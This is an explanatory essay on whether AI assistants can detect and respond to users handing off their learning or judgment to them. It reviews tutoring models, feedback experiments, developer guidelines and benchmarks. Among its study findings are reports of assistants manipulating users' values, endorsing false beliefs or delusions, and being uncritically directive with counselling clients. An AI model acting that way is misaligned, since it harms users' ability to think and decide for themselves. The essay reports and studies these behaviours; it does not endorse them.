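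A detector that tracked tasks would not flag this conversation, because drafting a message is an ordinary request. At most, only the first condition leaves a trace in the conversation, and that trace is incomplete. The transcript shows that the assistant criticised the partner, but the user may already have held the same view. It also doesn't include what the user does next or what they still believe in six months.

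The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this occurs. It also leaves the boundary of belief offloading unclear. The definition requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues allow in the discussion that the first two may be enough. Another problem is that people get many of their beliefs from others. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis and acts on it for years would meet all three conditions if the doctor were an AI system. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system generates or frames a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere, but a doctor making a diagnosis does much the same. Belief offloading therefore can't be bad in itself. It is more worrying for beliefs that people should be able to justify for themselves, such as a judgment about their partner or about how to vote.

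### What the user can already do

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a program that estimated students' ability as it taught them the programming language Lisp. The first lesson covered 35 rules, such as how to extract an item from a simple list. For each rule, the tutor estimated the probability that the student had learned it and revised the estimate after each step. It set extra exercises until every estimate reached 0.95.

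This method is now known as *Bayesian knowledge tracing*. It starts with the probability *P* that the student knows the rule. It also uses a slip rate *S*, the chance that someone who knows the rule gets the step wrong, and a guess rate *G*, the chance that someone who doesn't know it gets the step right. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the standard update after a correct answer:

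new *P* = *P*(1 − *S*) / [*P*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *P*)*G*]

The top line is the chance that the student knows the rule and answers correctly. The bottom line adds the chance that they don't know it but get the answer right anyway. If *P* is 0.5, *S* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.2, a correct unaided answer raises the estimate to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82

Now suppose the user has an assistant. Someone who doesn't know the rule can get the right answer by copying it, so the "guess" rate might rise to 0.9:

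0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5

A correct answer is now just as likely from a user who doesn't know the rule as from one who does, so it doesn't change the estimate of whether the user knows it.

| What the user did | Guess rate | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no help | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Wrong answer, no help | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Right answer, with help | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

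These slip and guess rates are typical for unaided work. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a system for simulating learners, uses a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.05 from earlier research.

A program that ignored the help and kept the guess rate at 0.2 would quickly overestimate what the student knows. One copied answer would raise its estimate to 0.82, and a second would raise it to 0.95, which counted as mastery in the Lisp tutor.

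Correcting the guess rate isn't enough, because knowledge tracing also raises its estimate after each problem to allow for learning. After the update above, it adds (1 − *P*) × *T*, where *T* is the chance that a student who didn't know the rule has just learned it. With BEAGLE's value of 0.25 for *T*, the estimate would pass 0.95 after nine copied answers, even though none of them was evidence of skill.

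Some users do learn from the help. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes help that supports the current attempt from help that teaches something the student can use on later problems, and the same help can do both. In the reading tutor they studied, according to Pradhan and colleagues, help increased learning and also affected guessing. So an assistant would have to estimate how much its explanation had taught the user, and it could confirm that estimate only by seeing the user attempt a later problem unaided.

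*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI raised performance during training by 1.67 standard deviations but made no detectable difference on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards.

Even a tutor built to trace knowledge makes mistakes. When Corbett and Anderson tested theirs on 25 students, its predictions of how often students would get each step right correlated fairly well with their actual accuracy (0.71). But students who had needed more exercises to reach the 0.95 threshold did worse on a quiz afterwards (correlation −0.44), so students with the same estimate seem to have known different amounts. One possible reason is that the tutor used the same slip, guess and learning rates for everyone. A chat assistant has a further problem, because nobody has divided essays, tax questions and letters into rules for it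 to trace.

### The stock–formation gap

Fan describes the same problem for whole populations. In Fan's terms, people draw on a *stock* of skill when they use an ability they already have, and are in *formation* while they are still building one. The terms apply to a person in one field at one time, so a senior programmer learning an unfamiliar library is in formation for that library.

Anthropic's Economic Index draws on more than four million conversations, but records of this kind contain tasks, styles of interaction and outputs, not what users could do alone before and after using AI. Experiments measure unaided ability, but in at most about a thousand people at a time. Fan calls this the *stock–formation gap*, meaning that the available data capture the use of existing expertise much more readily than the growth of new expertise.

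If a firm gave an assistant to 50 experienced accountants and 50 trainees, and each group completed a third more work, the firm's records would look equally good for both. They wouldn't show whether the trainees were learning to spot a suspicious set of accounts.

Fan compared AI exposure across 670 US occupations to illustrate whom the records cover. Exposure averaged 12 to 13 percent in occupations that usually require a degree, and less than 1 percent in those that require little preparation. This suggests that the records are weighted towards skilled work. But as Fan acknowledges, the comparison doesn't show who in those occupations is still learning.

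Fan claims only that existing records couldn't show whether AI has eroded skills across the population, not that it has. The argument is convincing, and it applies to detectors too. A developer can't use its chat logs alone to check whether a detector finds harmful substitution, because the logs don't contain the harm. The exceptions are platforms with built-in tests or contests, such as ALEKS and Codeforces.

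Fan proposes that researchers link consenting students' chats to later unaided tests on the same topics. Fan suggests planning for effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would require thousands of students.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a developer somehow built a good detector anyway. Assume that 2 percent of exchanges involve substitution that harms the user by the user's own standard, and that the detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 exchanges:

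| | Exchanges | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful substitution | 200 | 180 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, about 27 percent, are correct. This hypothetical detector is much more accurate than the one for pupils gaming a tutor, but its flags are hardly more reliable because its target is rarer. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1.8 percent.

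How often a detector is right depends partly on where it is used. On a homework site where 20 percent of exchanges were harmful, the same detector would be right about 82 percent of the time. A developer might therefore run it only where users are likely to be learning.

Waiting for a second flag on the same user helps less than it seems to, because the detector's errors are not independent. An experienced programmer who delegates to save time will do so again, and the detector will wrongly flag them again. If the errors were independent, two flags in a row would be right about 87 percent of the time.

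All these figures are assumptions, and nobody knows the real numbers. The prevalence also depends on whose goal counts, since many more homework exchanges are harmful when judged by the school's purpose than by what the pupil wants at the time.

### Asking the user

The most obvious remedy is to ask the user, for example, "Do you want to practise this or just get it done?" *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) tested an assistant that asked questions to find out how much the user knew about a topic before answering. After an average of 1.2 rounds of questions, it correctly identified a human participant's level of knowledge, out of five levels, in 56 to 77 percent of cases. Methods that relied on the query or on earlier conversations were right 16 to 22 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would be.

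The comparison is less fair than it looks. The queries were exam questions, and the researchers assigned each participant an expertise level to play, with a list of what they were supposed to know. The wording of a query therefore couldn't reveal anything about the person, though a real user's wording sometimes does. Participants also had no reason to hide their level, whereas a pupil who wants the answers will soon learn to claim to be a teacher checking them.

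Asking users about their goals may work better than asking about their ability, because users know whether they have an exam but many misjudge how well they would do on it.

Each question also delays someone who only wanted an answer. In the example above, an assistant that asked in every exchange would ask 50 questions for each harmful case, while one that asked only after a flag would ask fewer than four for each case the detector caught. So a detector whose flags are usually wrong may still be good enough to trigger a question, though not to justify a refusal. The question must also suit the person. In Cao and Huang's tests with simulated users, questions that were too hard for the users tended to frustrate them. The privacy risk is low if the assistant uses the reply once and then discards it.

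### Remembering earlier sessions

An assistant with memory can estimate a user's expertise from earlier ratings instead of asking each time. Park and colleagues had 40 students use a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business, and rate their own expertise for each of 1,270 queries on a five-point scale. Their system used ten of a student's earlier queries and ratings to estimate that student's rating for a new query. Its estimates were off by 0.49 points on average when it used only the text, and by 0.40 when it also used the timing of the student's key presses. Students with more expertise tended to type technical terms faster and more evenly.

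The best of the earlier methods, which was off by 1.16 points, is a weak baseline that makes the new system look very impressive. About half the ratings were "novice", and guessing "novice" for every query in the full dataset would be off by only about 0.95. Much of the improvement probably came from the ten rated queries. The typing data added less than a tenth of a point, which is a small gain for recording every key press, including words the user deleted before sending. The system also learned to predict how students rated themselves, which may differ from what they can do.

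Memory can also mislead a model, because people may use an assistant differently from one task to the next. Ten of the 15 linear algebra students who completed all three assignments changed how they used it between assignments. Guingrich and colleagues also warn that a model that remembers a user's views is more likely to agree with them, which could entrench beliefs the user first got from the model.

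Remembering takes almost no effort from the user, but it poses the greatest privacy risk, because a useful record of someone's abilities also shows what they can't do, and an employer or school might well want to see it. For research that links chats to test results, Fan recommends that students be able to opt out without penalty, that researchers keep the data for a limited time, and that nobody use the labels for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Fan also expects classifiers to misread effort most often among multilingual learners and people with disabilities. Fan's protections would also make sense for an assistant's memory. The assistant could store much less, too, since "exam in June, wants hints" is more useful than a hundred inferred skill levels and easier for the user to correct.

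### Occasional unaided attempts

An unaided attempt provides evidence about what the user can do alone, which aided work lacks. In the worked example, one correct attempt raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.82, one incorrect attempt lowers it to 0.11, and two correct attempts would raise it to 0.95.

Checking what a user can do alone can add little burden. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* tested whether students had retained earlier material by using extra questions that ALEKS inserted at random, as one in every 30 items. Because ALEKS chose these questions independently of its estimates of what each student knew, they could also reveal where those estimates were wrong. An assistant could similarly invite a user, from time to time, to try the next fraction problem before it helps.

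The test works only if the attempt is unaided. After AI tools spread, students' results on supervised ALEKS retention questions fell, but Fan notes that unsupervised results rose. A chat assistant can withhold its own help, but it can't stop the user from opening another one. Users who want to know whether they are learning have little reason to cheat, but pupils have plenty of reason to if their teacher will see the result. Showing the results only to the user would therefore make the test more accurate and less intrusive.

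Unaided attempts suit users who have said they want to learn or keep a skill. The experienced programmer and the carpenter with the shelf would find them annoying. Unaided attempts also suit tasks that recur in similar form, such as fraction problems. They are much harder to arrange for one-off work, such as a report on free buses, because the student may not have a second report to try alone.

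## Does telling users change what they do?

When an assistant seems to be doing a learner's thinking, it can give the answer and point out the pattern. This leaves the choice with the learner, but it helps only if the learner then does something differently. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK, using a system that classified people's requests for help and told them how they had been using it.

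Participants reviewed the rules for fractions, practised on ten problems, then took a six-problem test alone. One group practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that explained the method by default but gave the complete answer to anyone who asked. One of these groups had only the assistant. A second also received feedback on how they had used it, a third earned fewer points for right answers if they had asked for more help, and the last had both the feedback and the points scheme.

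### How the system classified requests

The system labeled each problem by the most help the participant had asked for: none, guided help, an intermediate result or the complete answer. A program found every number in the conversation, compared it with the problem's known answer and intermediate values, and noted whether the participant or the assistant had written it first. A language model then used these results and the conversation to choose the label.

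The researchers developed the classifier on 198 synthetic dialogues and tested it on another 198, some designed to be tricky. It gave the intended label every time. This shows that the classifier applies its rule consistently, but real users may write things that nobody thought to include in the synthetic dialogues.

One real participant asked for 18 × 21 and then asked the assistant to simplify 140/378, which gave the final answer of 10/27. The classifier labelled the simplified fraction an intermediate result because the participant had already worked out 140/378. That seems right, since the participant used the assistant as a calculator. But the classifier could make this distinction only because it had the worked solution, and an assistant helping with an essay has nothing similar.

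### A note after every problem

After each problem, participants in the feedback groups saw the right answer and then a short note written by a language model. The note had three parts:

- how they had used the assistant on that problem
- what this meant for their practice, for example that they had read the working but not produced it
- something only they could judge, such as whether they could have named the first step themselves

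A bar below the note showed who had done the working, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

The researchers instructed the model not to praise, blame or advise participants, and not to make the same point twice. They excluded advice because participants might follow it just to please the researchers. Neutral wording makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, since people who read nine notes about their AI use can probably guess what the study is about. The other groups saw no screen in place of the notes, so a pause between problems might have had some of the same effect without any notes.

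| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the complete answer | People who asked for at least one complete answer | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 39% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 38% | 67% |
| Assistant and points scheme | 15% | 41% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points scheme | 10% | 33% | 64% |

The main analysis compared the two groups that received feedback with the two that had the assistant but no feedback. Feedback lowered the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, where 1 means no effect) and raised the odds of solving a test problem (odds ratio 1.51). Both differences were about five percentage points. That is about one fewer request for a complete answer for every two people over nine practice problems, and about one more test problem solved for every three people.

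The researchers predicted both effects in advance and used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. The 95 percent intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for asking for answers and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, so neither result would quite pass an ordinary two-sided test. A simpler analysis of each person's average gives firmer evidence that people asked for fewer answers, but the interval for the test gain still includes zero. The notes probably changed what people asked for, but it is less certain that they improved people's skill. The study should be repeated with a test some days later.

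In an exploratory analysis, the feedback seemed to work mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. People who received only feedback were about as likely as the assistant-only group to ask for at least one complete answer. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for people with feedback.

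It is less clear why the notes had this effect. They were supposed to help people notice what they hadn't practised, but people who read them were no better at predicting their test scores. By contrast, in Engeler and Gilbert's training for reminder users, people judged themselves more accurately but behaved the same. So the notes may have worked by making people pause, or by making them feel watched.

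The points scheme had no significant effect on either main outcome. A right answer earned ten points with no help or only a hint, five with an intermediate result and one with a complete answer. People used the assistant less overall, even though hints didn't reduce their score. Not everyone understood the scheme. One participant asked for help "in the right direction so i easily earn 5 points", when they could have asked for a hint and still earned ten. The points also had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might work better.

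### Why AI did little harm in this experiment

People who had only the assistant scored three points lower on the test than people who practised without AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The feedback groups scored about the same as the group without AI. Feedback may have prevented a small loss, but there is no sign that people learned more with the assistant and feedback than they would have alone.

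In the earlier fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI did significantly worse. Maier and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how easily people could get answers. Fewer than 40 percent of their assistant-only group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61 percent of Liu's AI group said they used the assistant mainly for answers.

Other differences between the studies may matter as much. Maier's participants knew they would take a test alone, while Liu's lost their assistant without warning. In the picture-copying experiments, people who expected a test made up for most of the loss from heavy offloading. Maier's test also used new numbers, whereas Liu's began with a problem everyone had already been given.

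The two results may not conflict. The 95 percent interval for the effect of AI in Maier's study runs from a loss of ten points to a gain of five, which includes the six-point loss in Liu's better-designed fraction experiment.

If the explanation about access is right, a developer could prevent some of the harm without warnings by having the assistant explain the method first and give the answer only when asked. But every assistant in Maier's study worked this way, so the study can't show how much this default helped. Measuring that would require a comparison group whose assistant volunteered complete answers.

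### Making people think first

An older approach uses *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people do some thinking before they can use the AI's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI suggested replacements but identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

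When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing function followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing-function group picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the other group. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time.

Yet accuracy across all the meals was about the same, at 57 percent with forcing functions and 56 percent without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the correct ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing functions and 72 percent without. The extra scrutiny apparently led them to reject some good advice too. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, forcing functions would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

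People also rated the system with forcing functions as more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most clearly. Maier and colleagues found no such difference in who benefited from their notes.

Adding more questions doesn't necessarily help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental load, though people found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Asking both questions brought no further benefit.

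Requiring effort from people can also backfire. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's relied on the AI more when they no longer had to. The researchers recommend requiring this effort only when the AI isn't highly confident. That makes sense for catching errors, but it would do little to help learners, who can miss out on practice even when the AI is confident and right.

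### Making people plan first

Kewenig and colleagues tested a planning scaffold (temporary support for planning) with 297 people who each wrote two workplace briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half had to fill in two panels before the AI wrote a draft. One panel covered their message, reader and goal, and the other covered the structure and the issues to include. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

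The planners wrote slightly better briefs both times. A language model scored their first briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale and their second briefs 0.07 points higher. Human raters, who read a fifth of the briefs, scored the planners' briefs more than 0.4 points higher both times. However, the human raters saw the formatting, and the planners' briefs had more headings. The planners also gave the AI clearer instructions for the second brief.

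The planners spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. They also reported more mental load, rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. For the second brief, the differences in time and load largely disappeared.

Three days later, 65 percent of the planners who replied could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 percent of those without the scaffold. Only about half the participants replied, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

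This study measured something different from Maier's. Everyone used AI for both briefs, so the results suggest that planners became better at directing an AI but don't show whether they could write a better brief alone. The AI also generated the options in the panels, so it may have done part of the planning. Even after using the scaffold, 37 percent of the planners pasted in much of the task description as their prompt for the second brief, compared with 44 percent of the others.

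### A self-check that users start themselves

Users open PAUSE, Alam's self-check, themselves, so it doesn't interrupt them. They answer questions about their AI use over the past two weeks in four areas: reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. For example, they report how often they turn to AI before spending time framing a problem themselves. They also try to spot the flaw in a research claim and list uses for a common object in 90 seconds. They then get a score from 0 to 100 for each area, with suggestions such as writing a problem down in their own words before opening an AI tool. Everything runs in the browser, and the site stores no answers.

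A high score means more self-reported offloading, but Alam says it doesn't mean less ability. Someone who brings in AI early to organise a task but does the reasoning themselves could score high. The wording is meant to be neutral, but when users compare scores over time, the page labels falling scores "Improving", which implies that less offloading is better.

Alam reports no data from users, so there is no evidence yet that PAUSE changes what people do. It will probably reach mainly people who already wonder whether they rely on AI too much. It could still suit someone who wants an occasional review and dislikes being interrupted.

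### Would people resent or ignore the messages?

Messages about AI use could easily annoy people. Planning scaffolds and forcing functions both made people like the system less in some respects, even when they helped. Maier's notes seem to have been less demanding, since people who read them reported no more mental effort than the assistant-only group. But the researchers didn't ask whether the notes were annoying, and participants were paid to stay, while ordinary users who get annoyed can switch to another assistant.

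Some people would also find the messages patronising. An adult who asks for an answer may not want a comment on how they got it, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks. The message only describes what happened, comes with the full answer, and is easy to turn off. That is a good defence for users who have said they want to learn, but a much weaker one for everyone else, especially as many flags will be false alarms. Information alone may also do little for people like the chess players who kept asking for the best move even though they knew it was holding them back.

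The best-supported objection is that people soon stop paying attention to warnings. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded permission warnings much less by the end of three weeks. Attention lasted better when the warnings changed in appearance. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), people followed the varied warnings 20 percent more of the time. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) adds that attention recovers after a break, but that people who learn to ignore warnings in one place may ignore similar ones elsewhere.

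The number of reminders people get, and how often those reminders repeat, may affect their response more than how long they have been getting them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But their acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

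Suppose a clinician accepts a single reminder 25 percent of the time, and the rate falls by 30 percent with each one added:

| Reminders in a visit | Chance of accepting each one | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 0.34 |

In this example, the third reminder adds almost nothing and the fourth does harm. The real study compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, but it is still a good reason to use reminders sparingly.

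Timing and usefulness matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose. They welcomed alerts that saved them effort, and one staff member suggested an alert for when all of a patient's blood test results were back.

A message about someone's own learning may hold their attention better than a security warning because it concerns something they want, but it may also be easier to ignore because nothing bad happens right away if they do. Maier's participants saw nine notes in one session, so the results don't show how people would respond after a month.

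### What a flag might look like

Suppose a user has told their assistant that they are learning Python and want to be able to write programs alone. This afternoon they have pasted in four error messages and asked for corrected code each time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who repeatedly had AI fix or check their code got the lowest quiz scores. After giving the fourth correction, the assistant could add:

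> "I found the cause and wrote the fix for the last four errors, so you haven't had much practice working out what went wrong. Did you have a guess about this one before you pasted it in? I can start with a hint next time if you'd like."

Like Maier's notes, this describes what happened and what it meant for the user's practice, and includes a question only the user can answer. It doesn't claim the user has learned nothing, because the assistant can't know that. The user may have studied each fix carefully.

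The offer of a hint goes beyond what the experiment tested, since its notes couldn't include suggestions. Maier and colleagues go further in their proposal for general assistants. In their example, the assistant mentions that it has solved five calculus problems of the same type that week, points out which step the user hasn't been practising for the exam, and offers some practice on it. A specific offer like this is probably more useful than a neutral note, but it might feel more like nagging. Researchers could compare the two.

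Suppose the same user now works at an online shop. Late one evening they write that the checkout has stopped working and paste in four error messages. The pattern of requests is the same, but the assistant should just help fix the checkout. Customers are waiting and the user needs to concentrate, so a comment about practice would be as badly timed as the alerts that hospital staff dismiss. If the user wants to understand the errors, they can go over them the next day.

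The evidence suggests that the assistant should comment only after several similar requests in a row from someone who has said they want to learn. The assistant can learn little about a user from a single request for an answer, and Maier's notes mainly reduced repeated requests. The assistant should give the answer before the comment, so that users can get help without reading the comment. The threshold of four requests is a guess, because no experiment has compared different thresholds.

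One flag per session is probably enough, given how clinicians responded to repeated reminders. A later flag should point to something new, such as a step the user has handed over for the first time. Changing only the wording or colour might keep people's attention without giving them a reason to welcome the interruption.

If the user ignores the offer of a hint and pastes in a fifth error, the assistant should fix it without comment. If they say they don't want such messages, it should remember that and stop sending them.

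## Do today's assistants protect the user's own thinking?

An assistant is unlikely to mention that a learner has pasted in a fourth error unless its developer has trained or instructed it to. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how they want their models to behave, and both bear on how much people should depend on a model.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it. It's different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

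By this standard, the chess players' wish to improve counts for more than their wish to see the best move.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

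*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally or tries to win immediate approval. But OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

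Both documents allow an assistant to give the full answer and then mention a pattern. OpenAI's passage is harder to reconcile with an assistant withholding an answer because it predicts the user would rather have learned the method, unless the user has asked for that.

The angry email is an easy case because the assistant can give a one-sentence warning and the user can still send the email. The right response is less clear when a student asks for a fifth worked answer at midnight. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

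Written rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI has said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

### Study modes

Developers have also built study modes, in which an assistant teaches instead of just answering. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and later opened it to other Claude users. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. All three rely on questions, hints and step-by-step explanations. Users had to turn them on and could turn them off.

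By choosing a study mode, users tell the assistant that they want to learn, which it would otherwise have to infer. But a pupil who only wants the answers can leave the mode off. Even users who want to learn may turn it off when a problem gets difficult, much as the chess players pressed the button.

In the Turkish experiment, pupils who used the guarded tutor scored about the same on the exam as they would have without AI. A study mode might work as well as that tutor, or less well, because it lacks the tutor's solutions and teachers' notes and is used only by pupils who choose it.

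A school could test this fairly by turning a study mode on by default for a random half of its pupils, then recording how many leave it on and how both halves do in a supervised exam.

### How five models replied to people seeking counselling

Users who don't choose a study mode get the assistant's default behaviour. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) examines that behaviour in mental-health support. It defines *cognitive atrophy* as a pattern in which a model's replies shift coping, interpretation, decisions or emotional regulation from the user to the AI. The researchers rated only the replies and had no data on whether anyone's thinking got weaker, although the term suggests a decline in the user.

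The Cognitive Atrophy Bench test uses 1,576 records of real people seeking counselling, of which 1,212 are single questions and 364 are longer conversations. The researchers gave the clients' messages to five models, with only a short instruction to be helpful, and collected 42,230 replies.

Three experts in clinical psychology drew up a scheme of 20 attributes:

- five describe the client's message, such as how sensitive it is
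- ten describe the reply, such as whether it solves the problem or explores it, how directive it is, and whether its questions are open or closed
- five are yes-or-no flags for particular risks

The researchers then trained seven graduate students in clinical programmes to rate replies and highlight the words that justified each score. They dropped the student who agreed least with the experts. The other six matched the experts' ratings 78.8 percent of the time, although for six attributes a neighbouring rating counted as a match. The students made 5,324 judgments, so they rated at most about one reply in eight.

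The overall score is the average of four parts, which cover dependency, empathy, response style and the risk flags. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse.

| Model | Solving instead of exploring, single questions | Solving instead of exploring, conversations | Overall score, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
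| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

All five models tended to solve the client's problem, especially when they had only a single question to answer. They were also directive and tended to accept the client's account uncritically. In the longer conversations, overall scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.57.

Claude scored better overall on single questions mostly because it asked far more open questions. On that attribute, where lower is better, it scored 0.18, compared with about 0.9 for Gemini and Qwen. If Claude had scored 0.9 too, its overall score would have been about 0.58, close to theirs. On the dependency part, it scored 0.80, almost the same as their 0.81. Open questions invite the client to think, but Claude also gave nearly as much direct advice as the others. In the longer conversations, its advantage was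 broader, and it had the lowest dependency score of the five.

It is hard to say how bad these scores are because the main results compare the models only with one another, not with the human counsellors in the same records. A counsellor answering one written question, with no chance of a reply, would probably give direct advice too.

The overall score also doesn't account for whether the client wanted advice. The reviewers recorded whether clients were looking for a solution, but a directive reply counts as worse either way. Someone who asks which of two clinics to call may well, on reflection, endorse a plain recommendation. Badawi and colleagues report that the models adapted little to whether clients wanted a solution. But on single questions, GPT and Llama already scored so close to the maximum for problem-solving that they had little room to do more of it for clients who asked.

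Badawi and colleagues conclude that the pattern gets worse as a conversation goes on. The clearest evidence is that all five models asked fewer open questions by the tenth turn. Scores on that attribute, where higher means fewer open questions, rose by 0.20 for Claude and 0.32 for GPT. Other trends differed between models. For example, Gemini made more recommendations over time, while Qwen made fewer. The clients had written their later messages in response to a human counsellor, so the test can't show how a conversation would have developed if they had been replying to the model.

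### Simulated users who want to learn

*HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon and colleagues (2025), covers a wider range of requests. The researchers used language models to write messages from simulated users and to grade the replies of 20 assistants on six kinds of behaviour. Three concern whether the assistant takes over the user's thinking: encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user, and asking clarifying questions. The others are correcting misinformation, not manipulating the user's values, and keeping social boundaries.

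Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers and kinds of behaviour. More capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values.

That combination shows why a single agency score can mislead. An assistant might encourage people to learn and still push its own views on how they should live. The tests also rely on simulated users, which can't learn, so they don't show whether a reply that earns full marks for encouraging learning would get a real student to think or whether the student would skip to the answer.

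### What happened in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The conversations took place a month before Anthropic published its constitution, so the results don't show how well models trained on that text follow it.

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a chat log, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the chance that a conversation could have this effect. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands their illness. This creates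 the potential for harm even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

| Kind of potential | What could go wrong | Rated moderate | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The assistant supports a questionable belief | The assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The assistant's values replace the user's | The user regularly asks for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance |
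| Action distortion | The user hands over actions that should express their values | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life |

Value judgment distortion resembles belief offloading, and action distortion is closest to substitution. But help with technical or low-stakes tasks counts as harmless under the ratings for action distortion. A pupil who had Claude answer every fraction problem would probably not be counted, so the study can't show how common substitution is in homework or programming.

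#### How the classifiers worked

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence on the AI, and personal vulnerability. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret. It then wrote descriptions of what had happened, and software grouped similar ones so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

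The researchers checked the ratings against human labels. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, and the first filter kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating.

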